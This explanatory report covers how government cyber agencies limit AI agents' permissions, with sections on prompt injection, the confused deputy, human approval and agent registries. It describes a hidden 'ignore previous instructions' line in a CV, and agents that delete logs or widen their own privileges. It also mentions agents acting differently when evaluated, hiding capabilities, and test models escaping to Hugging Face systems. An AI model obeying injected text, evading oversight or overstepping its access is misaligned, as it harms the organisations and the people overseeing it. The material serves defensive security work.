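# Security agencies' limits on AI agents, and the control of agents' permissions

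## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean for it to hold permissions?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through other software without a person approving each step. For example, an agent can open a mailbox, find a thread, write a reply and send it, whereas a chatbot only drafts the text for someone to use. To do this, the agent needs permissions, which are rights to perform particular operations on particular resources, such as reading one mailbox or changing one calendar. Whoever sets up the agent decides which permissions it gets. Those permissions determine how useful the agent can be and how much damage it can do if it makes a mistake or an outsider steers it.

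National cyber security agencies are government bodies that advise public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and companies on protecting their computer systems, and receive reports of attacks. Six of them, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published on 1 May 2026. The guidance sets limits on the access that organisations should give to agents. Understanding these limits requires some idea of how an agent works and how computer systems decide who may do what.

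### The parts of an agent and the path of a request

The agencies describe an agent as a model with tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model picks the agent's next action and is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Tools are the software the agent uses to act, such as an email program or a payment system. Data sources, such as company documents or web search, supply information that the model did not learn in training. Memory keeps information from earlier steps, and planning workflows break a goal into smaller tasks. Some agents can also create other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job.

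Suppose an employee types, "Move Thursday's supplier meeting to Friday and tell everyone." The agent's program combines this instruction with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools to form a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The model returns text that names a tool and the inputs for it, in this case a search of Thursday's calendar. The model cannot open the calendar, so the program sends the request to the calendar service with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves who is asking. The calendar service checks the credential and either returns the entry or refuses. The program then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The model next outputs a request to change the date and, in the following round, a request to send an email. The process ends when the model produces a final answer for the employee.

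*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop. It says that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task. In the calendar example, each of those requests goes to a service that can refuse it. The service makes that check outside the model, so the check applies regardless of what text the model has produced.

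Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. Under MCP, the application controls which read-only data the model receives, while the model controls calls to tools that carry out actions. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, the original design of MCP included no authentication, and the protocol's developers began to add it after feedback from users.

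### Who is asking, and what they may do

The vocabulary of access control is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, for example with a password, and authorisation as granting access to certain information, for example with a list of the people who may open a file. They called the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability, so when something goes wrong, the records identify a principal.

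In their airline example, a reservations clerk may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights he handles. The airline might withhold the printing permission from the reservations clerk so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management. Both clerks can prove who they are, but they have different permissions. Modern systems often attach a set of permissions to a role, such as "boarding staff", and give everyone in the role the whole set. Roles save administrators a lot of work, but they also give a person or program the permissions for an entire job when the task at hand may need only one of them.

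Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system must check every access to every object. They were sceptical of designs that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed since.

A service that deals with an agent often has to authenticate two parties. As South explains, it has to confirm the agent software's identity, as well as which human the agent is acting for and what that person meant to delegate.

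A crude way to let a program act for someone is to give it that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects.

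OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The scope is what the token allows its holder to do, such as read photos but not delete them. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The photo site checks the token and releases the pictures. The printing service never handles her password. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token of the same or narrower scope when the old one expires, so its access can last much longer than any single token.

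Many tokens work for anyone who gets hold of them. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that organisations often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. They add that API keys, the fixed strings that many online services accept in place of a login, typically give access to everything the service offers.

Hardt's standard also covers a program that acts on its own behalf. The program authenticates with its own credentials and receives access that someone arranged in advance. Organisations commonly give such a program, for example a nightly backup job, a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to an employee.

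### Borrowed access and an agent's own identity

An agent can run with a person's access or with its own. The quickest way to set one up is to run it on an employee's laptop under the employee's account. It can then do whatever the employee can do, even if the employee only asked it to tidy a spreadsheet. The logs attribute every action to the employee, so an investigator cannot easily tell the person's decisions from the agent's. NIST treats this as a return to password sharing, which security staff have spent decades trying to stop. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that the arrangement is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally, and they expect the practice to continue.

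Alternatively, the joint guidance advises developers to make the agent a separate principal with its own keys or certificates. Such an agent can still work for a particular user. South wants it to prove what the user delegated to it while remaining identifiable as separate from the user. A log entry could then show that the scheduling agent moved a meeting on Maria's behalf, and an administrator could withdraw the agent's access without locking Maria out of her calendar.

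A separate identity shows who did something, but it doesn't determine how much access an agent should have. An agent with its own account may well have more access than the person giving it instructions. Some agents also switch between acting on their own authority, such as when running a scheduled job, and acting on a user's authority, such as when answering a question. South also found no popular protocol that supports one agent serving a whole team in a shared chat channel, where members may have different permission levels.

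### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also argued that if only a few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses it. The military rule of "need to know" applies the same idea to people.

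An agent that schedules meetings for one employee needs access to that employee's calendar. The agencies cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meeting data as an example of overly broad permissions. This fault falls under what the software-security group OWASP calls excessive agency.

Least privilege concerns how much access a program holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a problem with whose access a program is using at a given moment. Hardy's story, which he called nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and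 one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, a trusted program that is induced to use its own permissions for a person who lacks them.

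Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and nobody without access to the billing file could produce a ticket for it.

Narrower permissions would have only partly solved the problem at Tymshare. A licence to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but users could still have overwritten the statistics, which Hardy pointed out also need protection. The joint guidance describes a similar hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent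 carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments using its own permissions, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

### Prompt injection

An attacker may need only to place text where an agent will read it, whereas Hardy's user needed to know the name of a file. In this attack, called prompt injection, the text makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

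David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and includes the CV in the same prompt. The candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as a command, although the candidate never had access to the system.

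Older software has a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's CV all arrive as one sequence of text, and the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark the untrusted passages. Both make an attack harder, but neither separates instructions from data inside the model.

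He therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. He bases this on how models work, and accepts that he may be wrong. But if he is right, permissions matter a great deal. He puts the potential damage from an agent that can call tools at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An injected agent that can only read a calendar will leak appointments, but an attacker can gain much more from one that can also send email and pay invoices.

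### Why nobody can list an agent's calls in advance

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, which is reasonable for ordinary software. A payroll program follows rules its programmers wrote and takes input through buttons and forms, so an administrator can work out which tables it needs to read and which it needs to change. An agent receives a loosely worded request, perhaps with an email thread or an invoice attached, and the model works out the steps as it goes.

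The steps may differ from one run to the next, even when the prompts are identical. The joint guidance attributes this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the text the model receives, and changes in the agent's surroundings. In the calendar example, the agent might look up the supplier's address in old emails once and in the customer database the next time. Agents may also chain tools together in sequences that nobody anticipated. An administrator can list the tools connected to an agent until someone connects a new one, but she cannot write down beforehand which tools the agent will call, in what order, or with what inputs.

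Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed." Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has since released a summary of the comments and is still inviting feedback on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as the project's final product has yet to appear.

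Organisations that deploy agents have to set permissions before they know what the agent will do. An agent allowed only the calls they can foresee will sometimes stop halfway through a task, while one allowed everything it might need will hold access that most of its tasks never use. South says that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege.

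## What do security agencies say agents must not be allowed to do?

The six agencies set two central limits in their joint guidance. Organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and they should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. More specific limits, scattered among more than a hundred recommended practices, cover agents that change their own permissions, pass permissions to other agents, write to logs, or take high-impact actions without a person's approval.

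### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote the guidance with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership. The NSA released its copy on 30 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*, and CISA (2026) announced the guidance a day later.

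The agencies address governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. They give separate recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent, and mark each set as most relevant to developers, vendors or operators. They focus on agents built on large language models. They say the guidance is needed because agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they already support "mission-critical capabilities". This use seems inconsistent with the rule that confines agents to low-risk tasks.

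### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical case. They begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions determine how much risk it can introduce. This class covers agents with excessive permissions, such as the procurement agent described earlier, and stolen identities. An attacker who steals an agent's secret key can act as that agent, and theft is easier when an organisation never changes its keys or shares one key among several agents. Detection software usually looks for unusual behaviour, so it may miss an attacker who uses a trusted identity.

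Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make when setting up a system. In the agencies' example, a company has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its permissions, and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on saved authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request. The company has also not properly separated its agents, so the attacker can move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to reusing old approvals applies to this case.

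Behaviour risks can arise without any attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. It would meet its goal but leave the system open to attack. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or given false information. Tests before deployment may therefore give a misleading picture of an agent.

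Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which no single bug causes the failure. A group of agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for one another. A small flaw makes them pass ambiguous subtasks back and forth until they strain the system's resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Eventually one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the group.

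Accountability risks concern the difficulty of tracing an error after it happens. If several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, investigators may have only fragmented logs and no clear way to tell which agent caused the error.

### Limits on what agents do and what they can reach

The agencies' limits vary in strictness, and the agencies do not use the phrase "red line" for them. Some are bans, which apply even if someone approves the action. Others are conditions, which allow an action once a requirement is met, or defaults, which apply until someone changes them. All of them are advice, but the difference matters to anyone configuring an agent.

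The agencies say that agents should "never" be given broad or unrestricted access, so that a small failure does not become a large one. In their example, an organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. If it had had access only to the files that patching requires, it could have installed the patch but not deleted the logs.

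The agencies give no measure of when access is too broad, but in each of their examples the agent's access extends well beyond its task. The calendar bot can read everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's, an email assistant can write to any inbox, and the patching agent can change files unrelated to patches. The same access could therefore be acceptable for one agent and too broad for another.

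The agencies rule out broad access in general, and the word "especially" marks sensitive data and critical systems as the cases they consider worst. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* mistakenly applies the ban only to those cases. A company that followed that version might give an agent broad access to its ordinary office systems, which the agencies also advise against.

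The agencies also phrase the restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks as a ban. They restrict agents this way because they doubt that anyone can fully assess an agent's security risks before deployment, and they expect the risks to become harder to predict and contain as organisations give agents more authority. If nobody can rule out mistakes, it makes sense to use agents where mistakes would do little harm. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

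The agencies also say developers should include mechanisms so that an agent approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". For example, an agent that summarises customer complaints might have access to the refund system so that it can check past payments. It might then decide that the best way to resolve a complaint is to issue a refund. The agencies want developers to set explicit bounds on an agent's planning and to build in points where a person can interrupt or must approve. The limit is conditional because it covers only what the agent does "autonomously", so a person could still move the agent into riskier work.

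### Limits on an agent's control over its own access

Least privilege achieves little if an agent can give itself more privileges, so the agencies tell developers to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". Without this ban, an attacker who had injected instructions into an agent could start by telling it to widen its access. An agent that was refused permission halfway through a task might also widen its own access to finish the job.

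The same recommendation covers delegation, in which one agent passes some of its authority to another. The agencies object to "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". An expiry timer ends the delegated permission at a set time. A grant chain records who gave which permission to whom, for example from an employee to a research agent and from that agent to a sub-agent that searches contracts. These requirements address the risk that agents create sub-agents and long chains of delegation that their operators cannot see. Without them, a permission that a sub-agent needed for ten minutes could last for months, and nobody could trace where it came from.

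The sentence is ambiguous. The more sensible interpretation is that agents must never change their own privileges, and may delegate only with approval, an expiry time and a record. A very literal reading might let an agent delegate without approval, or even change its own privileges, as long as it set an expiry time and kept a record. The first interpretation also fits the agencies' advice elsewhere to adjust permissions for each subtask and revoke elevated rights as soon as it ends. Under that advice, an agent's permissions can change often, but someone or something other than the agent has to authorise the change.

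The agencies also say organisations should keep a trusted registry, a list of known agents with their identities and authorised roles, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. The system refuses unknown agents until an administrator registers them, which guards against impostors and against agents that someone set up and then forgot. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, since an unmaintained list will soon be wrong. A registry does much less against an attacker who has stolen a registered agent's key, so the agencies also want agents to prove their identity again before every privileged request.

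The agencies advise operators to ban agents from changing logs by isolating the agents in enclaves, closed-off parts of the system, "with no write access to logs". An agent that can edit the logs can erase evidence of its own mistakes or of an attacker's work, as the patching agent did. Since the agencies also want comprehensive records of what every agent does, some other component has to write them.

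Elsewhere, the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. This is compatible with the ban if an agent can only request a deletion and a separate program carries it out after a person approves.

### Limits on what an agent may do alone

Even an agent with narrow permissions may do serious damage. A database agent that legitimately maintains customer records could delete the wrong ones. The agencies therefore want organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network), where an error would do serious damage.

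This limit is a condition that varies with the stakes. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. For high stakes, they want the agents to agree and a person to approve as well. They let each organisation decide which actions fall into which group.

The agencies say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that the agent must not make this decision. If an agent could classify its own actions, it might label a mass deletion as routine maintenance, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in an attacker's text. The deletion would then go ahead without approval, even though the approval rule was still in place.

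Designers cannot foresee every step an agent will take, but they can write rules for types of action, such as all deletions or all payments. The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For situations that no rule covers, they recommend a fail-safe default in which the agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person.

That default gives the agent some influence over when a person gets involved, at least where the agent has to recognise that it is uncertain. This need not conflict with the ban, because an agent can safely request more approvals than the designers require as long as it cannot skip the required ones. But an agent that is confident and wrong will not stop, so the default cannot replace rules that designers set in advance.

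### What counts as a low-risk task?

The agencies never define "low-risk". Their three factors for classifying actions help, but they come without thresholds. An agent that books meeting rooms is easy to classify as low-risk, because a wrong booking does little harm and someone can cancel it. An agent that schedules meetings for a chief executive takes equally harmless actions, but the calendar may reveal a planned merger or a medical appointment, so the task might count as low-risk and still be sensitive. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds, and a hospital's will probably differ from a clothing retailer's.

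It is also unclear how long the restriction should last. The agencies' advice could mean that organisations should keep agents to low-risk tasks until the agencies change it, or that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and can give agents riskier work as they prove reliable.

The plain wording favours the strict reading. The agencies say that organisations should "only" use agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they attach no exception or end date. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and last modified on 10 September, has the same sentence about low-risk tasks as the Australian edition. Its preceding sentence differs slightly, advising organisations to adopt agents "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use.

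Much of the rest of the joint guidance supports the graduated reading. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks may follow. They recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, and continuously evaluating agents to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. They also describe controls for high-stakes actions in some detail, including credentials that an agent receives only when it needs them. These controls suggest that the agencies expect agents to take some high-stakes actions.

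Some of these objections to the strict reading have reasonable answers, but the answers do not fully explain why the agencies would describe a process for expanding an agent's scope as well as its autonomy. A low-risk task can contain a high-impact action, as when routine patching leads to the deletion of logs, so the controls would still be useful. An organisation could also let an agent work more independently without giving it riskier tasks. And when the agencies mention that agents support mission-critical capabilities, they may be describing what organisations already do rather than approving of it.

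Summaries of the guidance differ on the restriction to low-risk tasks. CISA's announcement left it out, though it listed the limit on broad access among the main recommendations. TechInformed, a trade publication, wrote that organisations should start with low-risk tasks "before expanding agent autonomy". Biometric Update wrote that agents should "ideally" do only low-risk work, but the agencies did not include that qualifier.

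The graduated reading fits more of the document, but in practice it allows less than it first appears to, because expanding an agent's role depends on evaluating the agent and the agencies have little confidence in current evaluations. They warn that existing methods may give different results after minor changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They also give no error rate or trial period that would justify moving an agent to riskier work. Under either reading, an organisation that takes these warnings seriously would keep most of its agents on low-risk tasks for now. The two readings would lead to different decisions if, for example, an agent had worked well for a year and its owner wanted to let it make payments. The strict reading forbids this, whereas the graduated reading would allow it with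 strong controls and human approval.

### The British readiness test

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offered a simpler test in its blog post *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (15 May 2026), which the magazine New Business reprinted. If an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions", the agent is not ready for deployment. Failing on any one of the three is enough, so an organisation that records everything an agent does but cannot stop it would fail the test.

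The test applies to the organisation as much as to the agent. The same agent could be ready for a bank whose staff watch it around the clock but not for a small firm that checks the logs once a month. The NCSC also wants organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It says these people need both the power and the incentive to step in.

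"Understand" is the hardest part to satisfy. The NCSC concedes that the inner workings of advanced AI models are notoriously difficult to interpret, and that an agent's range of tools makes its behaviour even harder to explain. It probably means that an organisation should know what the agent can reach, what it is for, and what could happen if it went wrong. If organisations had to explain why the model chose each action, probably no current agent would pass. The joint guidance has a similar prerequisite, that organisations build in only components whose risks the owner fully understands and accepts.

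Monitoring is also hard because agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Containment depends much less on following an agent's decisions in real time, since an organisation can restrict what an agent can access even if it can't predict what the agent will try.

The NCSC's post supports both readings on low-risk tasks. It describes the joint guidance as explaining why organisations should "use agents only for low-risk tasks", but it also recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots and building confidence before expanding their scope. The NCSC has since published interim advice and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported in August.

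### Agents in cyber defence

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave the clearest official support for the graduated reading in a statement on 24 July 2026, responding to an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber capabilities, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when they left their testing environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform AI researchers use to share models and data. The directorate warned about the risks of autonomous agents but encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security. It judged that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

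Agents would be difficult to use for cyber defence if they were strictly limited to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some of the work may qualify, such as sorting duplicate alerts. But an agent that investigates a break-in may have to read confidential records, and one that responds to it may have to disable accounts or disconnect machines. If it disconnects the wrong machine, it could interrupt a hospital's services or stop a factory. But if it waits for a person, an attacker can use the delay to spread further.

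ASD advises organisations to begin with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature, and it wants people to approve high-impact or sensitive actions. This implies that agents may sometimes take part in sensitive work, with a person's approval.

ASD evidently sees no conflict between its statement and the joint guidance, because in that statement it also urges organisations to read the guidance. ASD is one of the guidance's six authors, so its view is good evidence of what they meant. However, it did not speak for the other five, and its statement did not change the original rule.

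### Are agencies in other countries stricter?

The French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, take a similar view to the Five Eyes agencies on access but a different view on tasks. They jointly wrote a paper on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each request instead of trusting it because it comes from inside the network. In its summary of the paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), ANSSI recommends limiting the access rights of systems built on language models, making their decision-making transparent, and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. This advice covers language-model systems in general, whereas the Five Eyes agencies wrote specifically about agents.

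ANSSI's summary does not restrict agents to low-risk tasks. In its recommendation on critical decisions, the agency assumes that a language model may contribute to them if a person supervises. That is looser than the strict reading of the Five Eyes rule and close to the graduated reading. The paper may also be older than the joint guidance. ANSSI's page for the paper gives the date as 12 May 2026, but the agency's list of publications, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, gives 11 August 2025.

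*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a page from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) dated 17 June, presents an addendum on agents for public consultation. The addendum supplements guidelines from 2024 and a companion guide, which CSA describes as measures that system owners "may consider". The companion guide's wording is softer than the "never" and "only" of the Five Eyes agencies, but this does not show that the controls for agents are weaker.

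The Chinese authorities have concentrated on a single product, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly. On 10 March 2026 the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, issued an alert about it. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that, according to CNCERT, improper installation and use had already caused serious security concerns, and that prompt injection through web pages could make the agent leak sensitive information. According to the news service Coinlive, CNCERT's recommendations included keeping the agent's management port off the public internet, isolating the agent and limiting its excessive privileges. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that, later that month, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

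Most of this advice resembles the Five Eyes agencies' recommendations but gives more detail about one program. The Chinese authorities may have gone further in workplaces. TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks* described official curbs on using the agent at work. A complete office ban on one agent would be stricter than the joint guidance, which bans no product. But the CNCERT notice that TechRadar cited was about careless installation and configuration, and businesses and local governments were still experimenting with OpenClaw at the time.

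## Are these limits binding, and do organisations keep to them?

The six agencies' joint guidance is not legally binding. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, although giving an agent unrestricted access might breach a contract or a privacy law. Governments can make such advice mandatory for their own departments and suppliers, and Australia has gone some way towards doing so. There is little evidence on how many organisations follow the limits, and much of it comes from surveys involving companies that sell security products.

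### Is there a federal requirement?

The agencies set out their limits as things organisations "should" do and practices they "recommend". They set no deadlines, ask for no reports and name no penalties. In their disclaimer, they describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and reject liability for losses from relying on it. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NSA calls its version a "cybersecurity information sheet". The law firm A&O Shearman also treats the limits as recommendations in its summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

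Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, wrote in the trade publication MeriTalk that knowing what an agent can reach is now "a named federal security requirement". He said the core instruction is to find out exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to review that inventory as its access changes.

The agencies recommend a registry of agents and their roles, an approved list of tools, and regular audits of changes to privileges, but they don't require any of these measures. They also don't ask for a single inventory of everything each agent can reach, though keeping one would be a sensible way to follow the guidance.

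Kovalsky has a stronger case when he says that two older documents, Executive Order 14028 and the White House memorandum M-22-09, already require continuous verification "in principle". Both direct federal agencies towards zero trust, but they are general rules about access to government systems, and neither sets the limits on agents that appear in the joint guidance.

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, requires them to list their uses of AI in an inventory every year, with limited exceptions (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2026). A benefits office might have to report that it uses an agent to sort claims, for example. To check the agent's permissions, someone would also need to know which databases it can read and which records it can change. Netskope's *Federal AI Security Playbook* (2026) advises agencies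 to treat the inventory as a map of what attackers could target, but it can only serve that purpose if agencies add those details.

### Binding rules in the United States

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must carry out. It issued one in June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The directive was about how quickly agencies must patch software (Federal News Network, *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities*, 2026). The same outlet had earlier expected a directive on securing large language models (*CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive*, 2026).

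A binding rule on agents might need a test that inspectors can check, like the one in the patching directive. CISA lists four risk factors: whether the software faces the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give them partial or total control. If a flaw meets at least three of these, an agency has three days to fix it, and an inspector can check whether it did. The security agencies' rule on low-risk tasks has no comparable test, so an inspector would first have to decide what "low-risk" means.

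Even a clear rule can be hard to follow. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

CISA has continued to rely on advice for other AI risks. In October it joined the NSA and other federal agencies in issuing guidance on how AI developers should secure the closed environments where they test models. That guidance is also voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using agents against federal agencies and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reported that CISA recommended least privilege as one defence but could cite a binding directive for patching.

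NIST's work could eventually lead to firmer rules. Federal agencies already have to protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and NIST is now developing control overlays for AI systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. If there were an overlay for AI agents, each agency would not have to work out for itself which controls matter and how to adapt them.

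NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. However, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), has only one outline, which is for predictive AI. NIST last updated the page on 20 October, when it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order.

### From advice to authorisation in Australia

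In September 2026, four months after the joint guidance came out, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) added controls for agents to its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of numbered security measures. According to ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), every agent should have its own identity and only the tools, functions and permissions that its purpose requires. Organisations should also keep a register of each agent's owner, business purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and accessible data. This register is much closer to the inventory that Kovalsky described than anything in the joint guidance.

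ASD also tightened an existing control. It used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval, with each organisation defining which actions were risky. It now recommends that these applications require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

None of the September changes restricts agents to low-risk tasks. The control on human approval assumes that agents will sometimes take sensitive actions, which fits the graduated reading of the joint guidance better than the strict one.

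The manual is also advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says that no organisation is legally required to comply with it unless legislation or a lawful direction requires it to. The manual carries almost the same disclaimer as the joint guidance. But Australian departments also work under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which is government policy.

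Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Entities that must follow the PSPF*, non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the main federal departments, must apply the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). For corporate Commonwealth entities and wholly owned Commonwealth companies, applying it is better practice. State agencies apply it to classified federal information under agreements between governments.

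Home Affairs has used the framework to direct departments to ASD's advice. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* described a 2026 advisory that points them to the manual and to the Essential Eight, ASD's list of eight basic security measures. Government entities must already follow parts of the Essential Eight, including a set standard for patching applications, which shows how a security agency's advice can become an obligation. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research firm Forrester compares the joint guidance to the Essential Eight and expects public and private organisations to adopt it. Forrester has an interest in that prediction because it promotes its own framework as an easier way to meet the guidance.

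Departments apply the PSPF according to their own risks, so they need not adopt every control in the manual. Before a system goes into use, an assessor checks its security controls, and an authorising officer, usually the organisation's chief information security officer, decides whether to accept the remaining risks. The officer can approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with fewer functions or an expiry date.

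Suppose a department wants an agent to check grant applications, and the assessor finds that the agent can edit payment records it only needs to read. The authorising officer could refuse authorisation until the department removes the editing permission, and could withdraw it if someone later restored the permission. A recommendation can therefore limit what a particular agent may do, even though no law mentions the recommendation.

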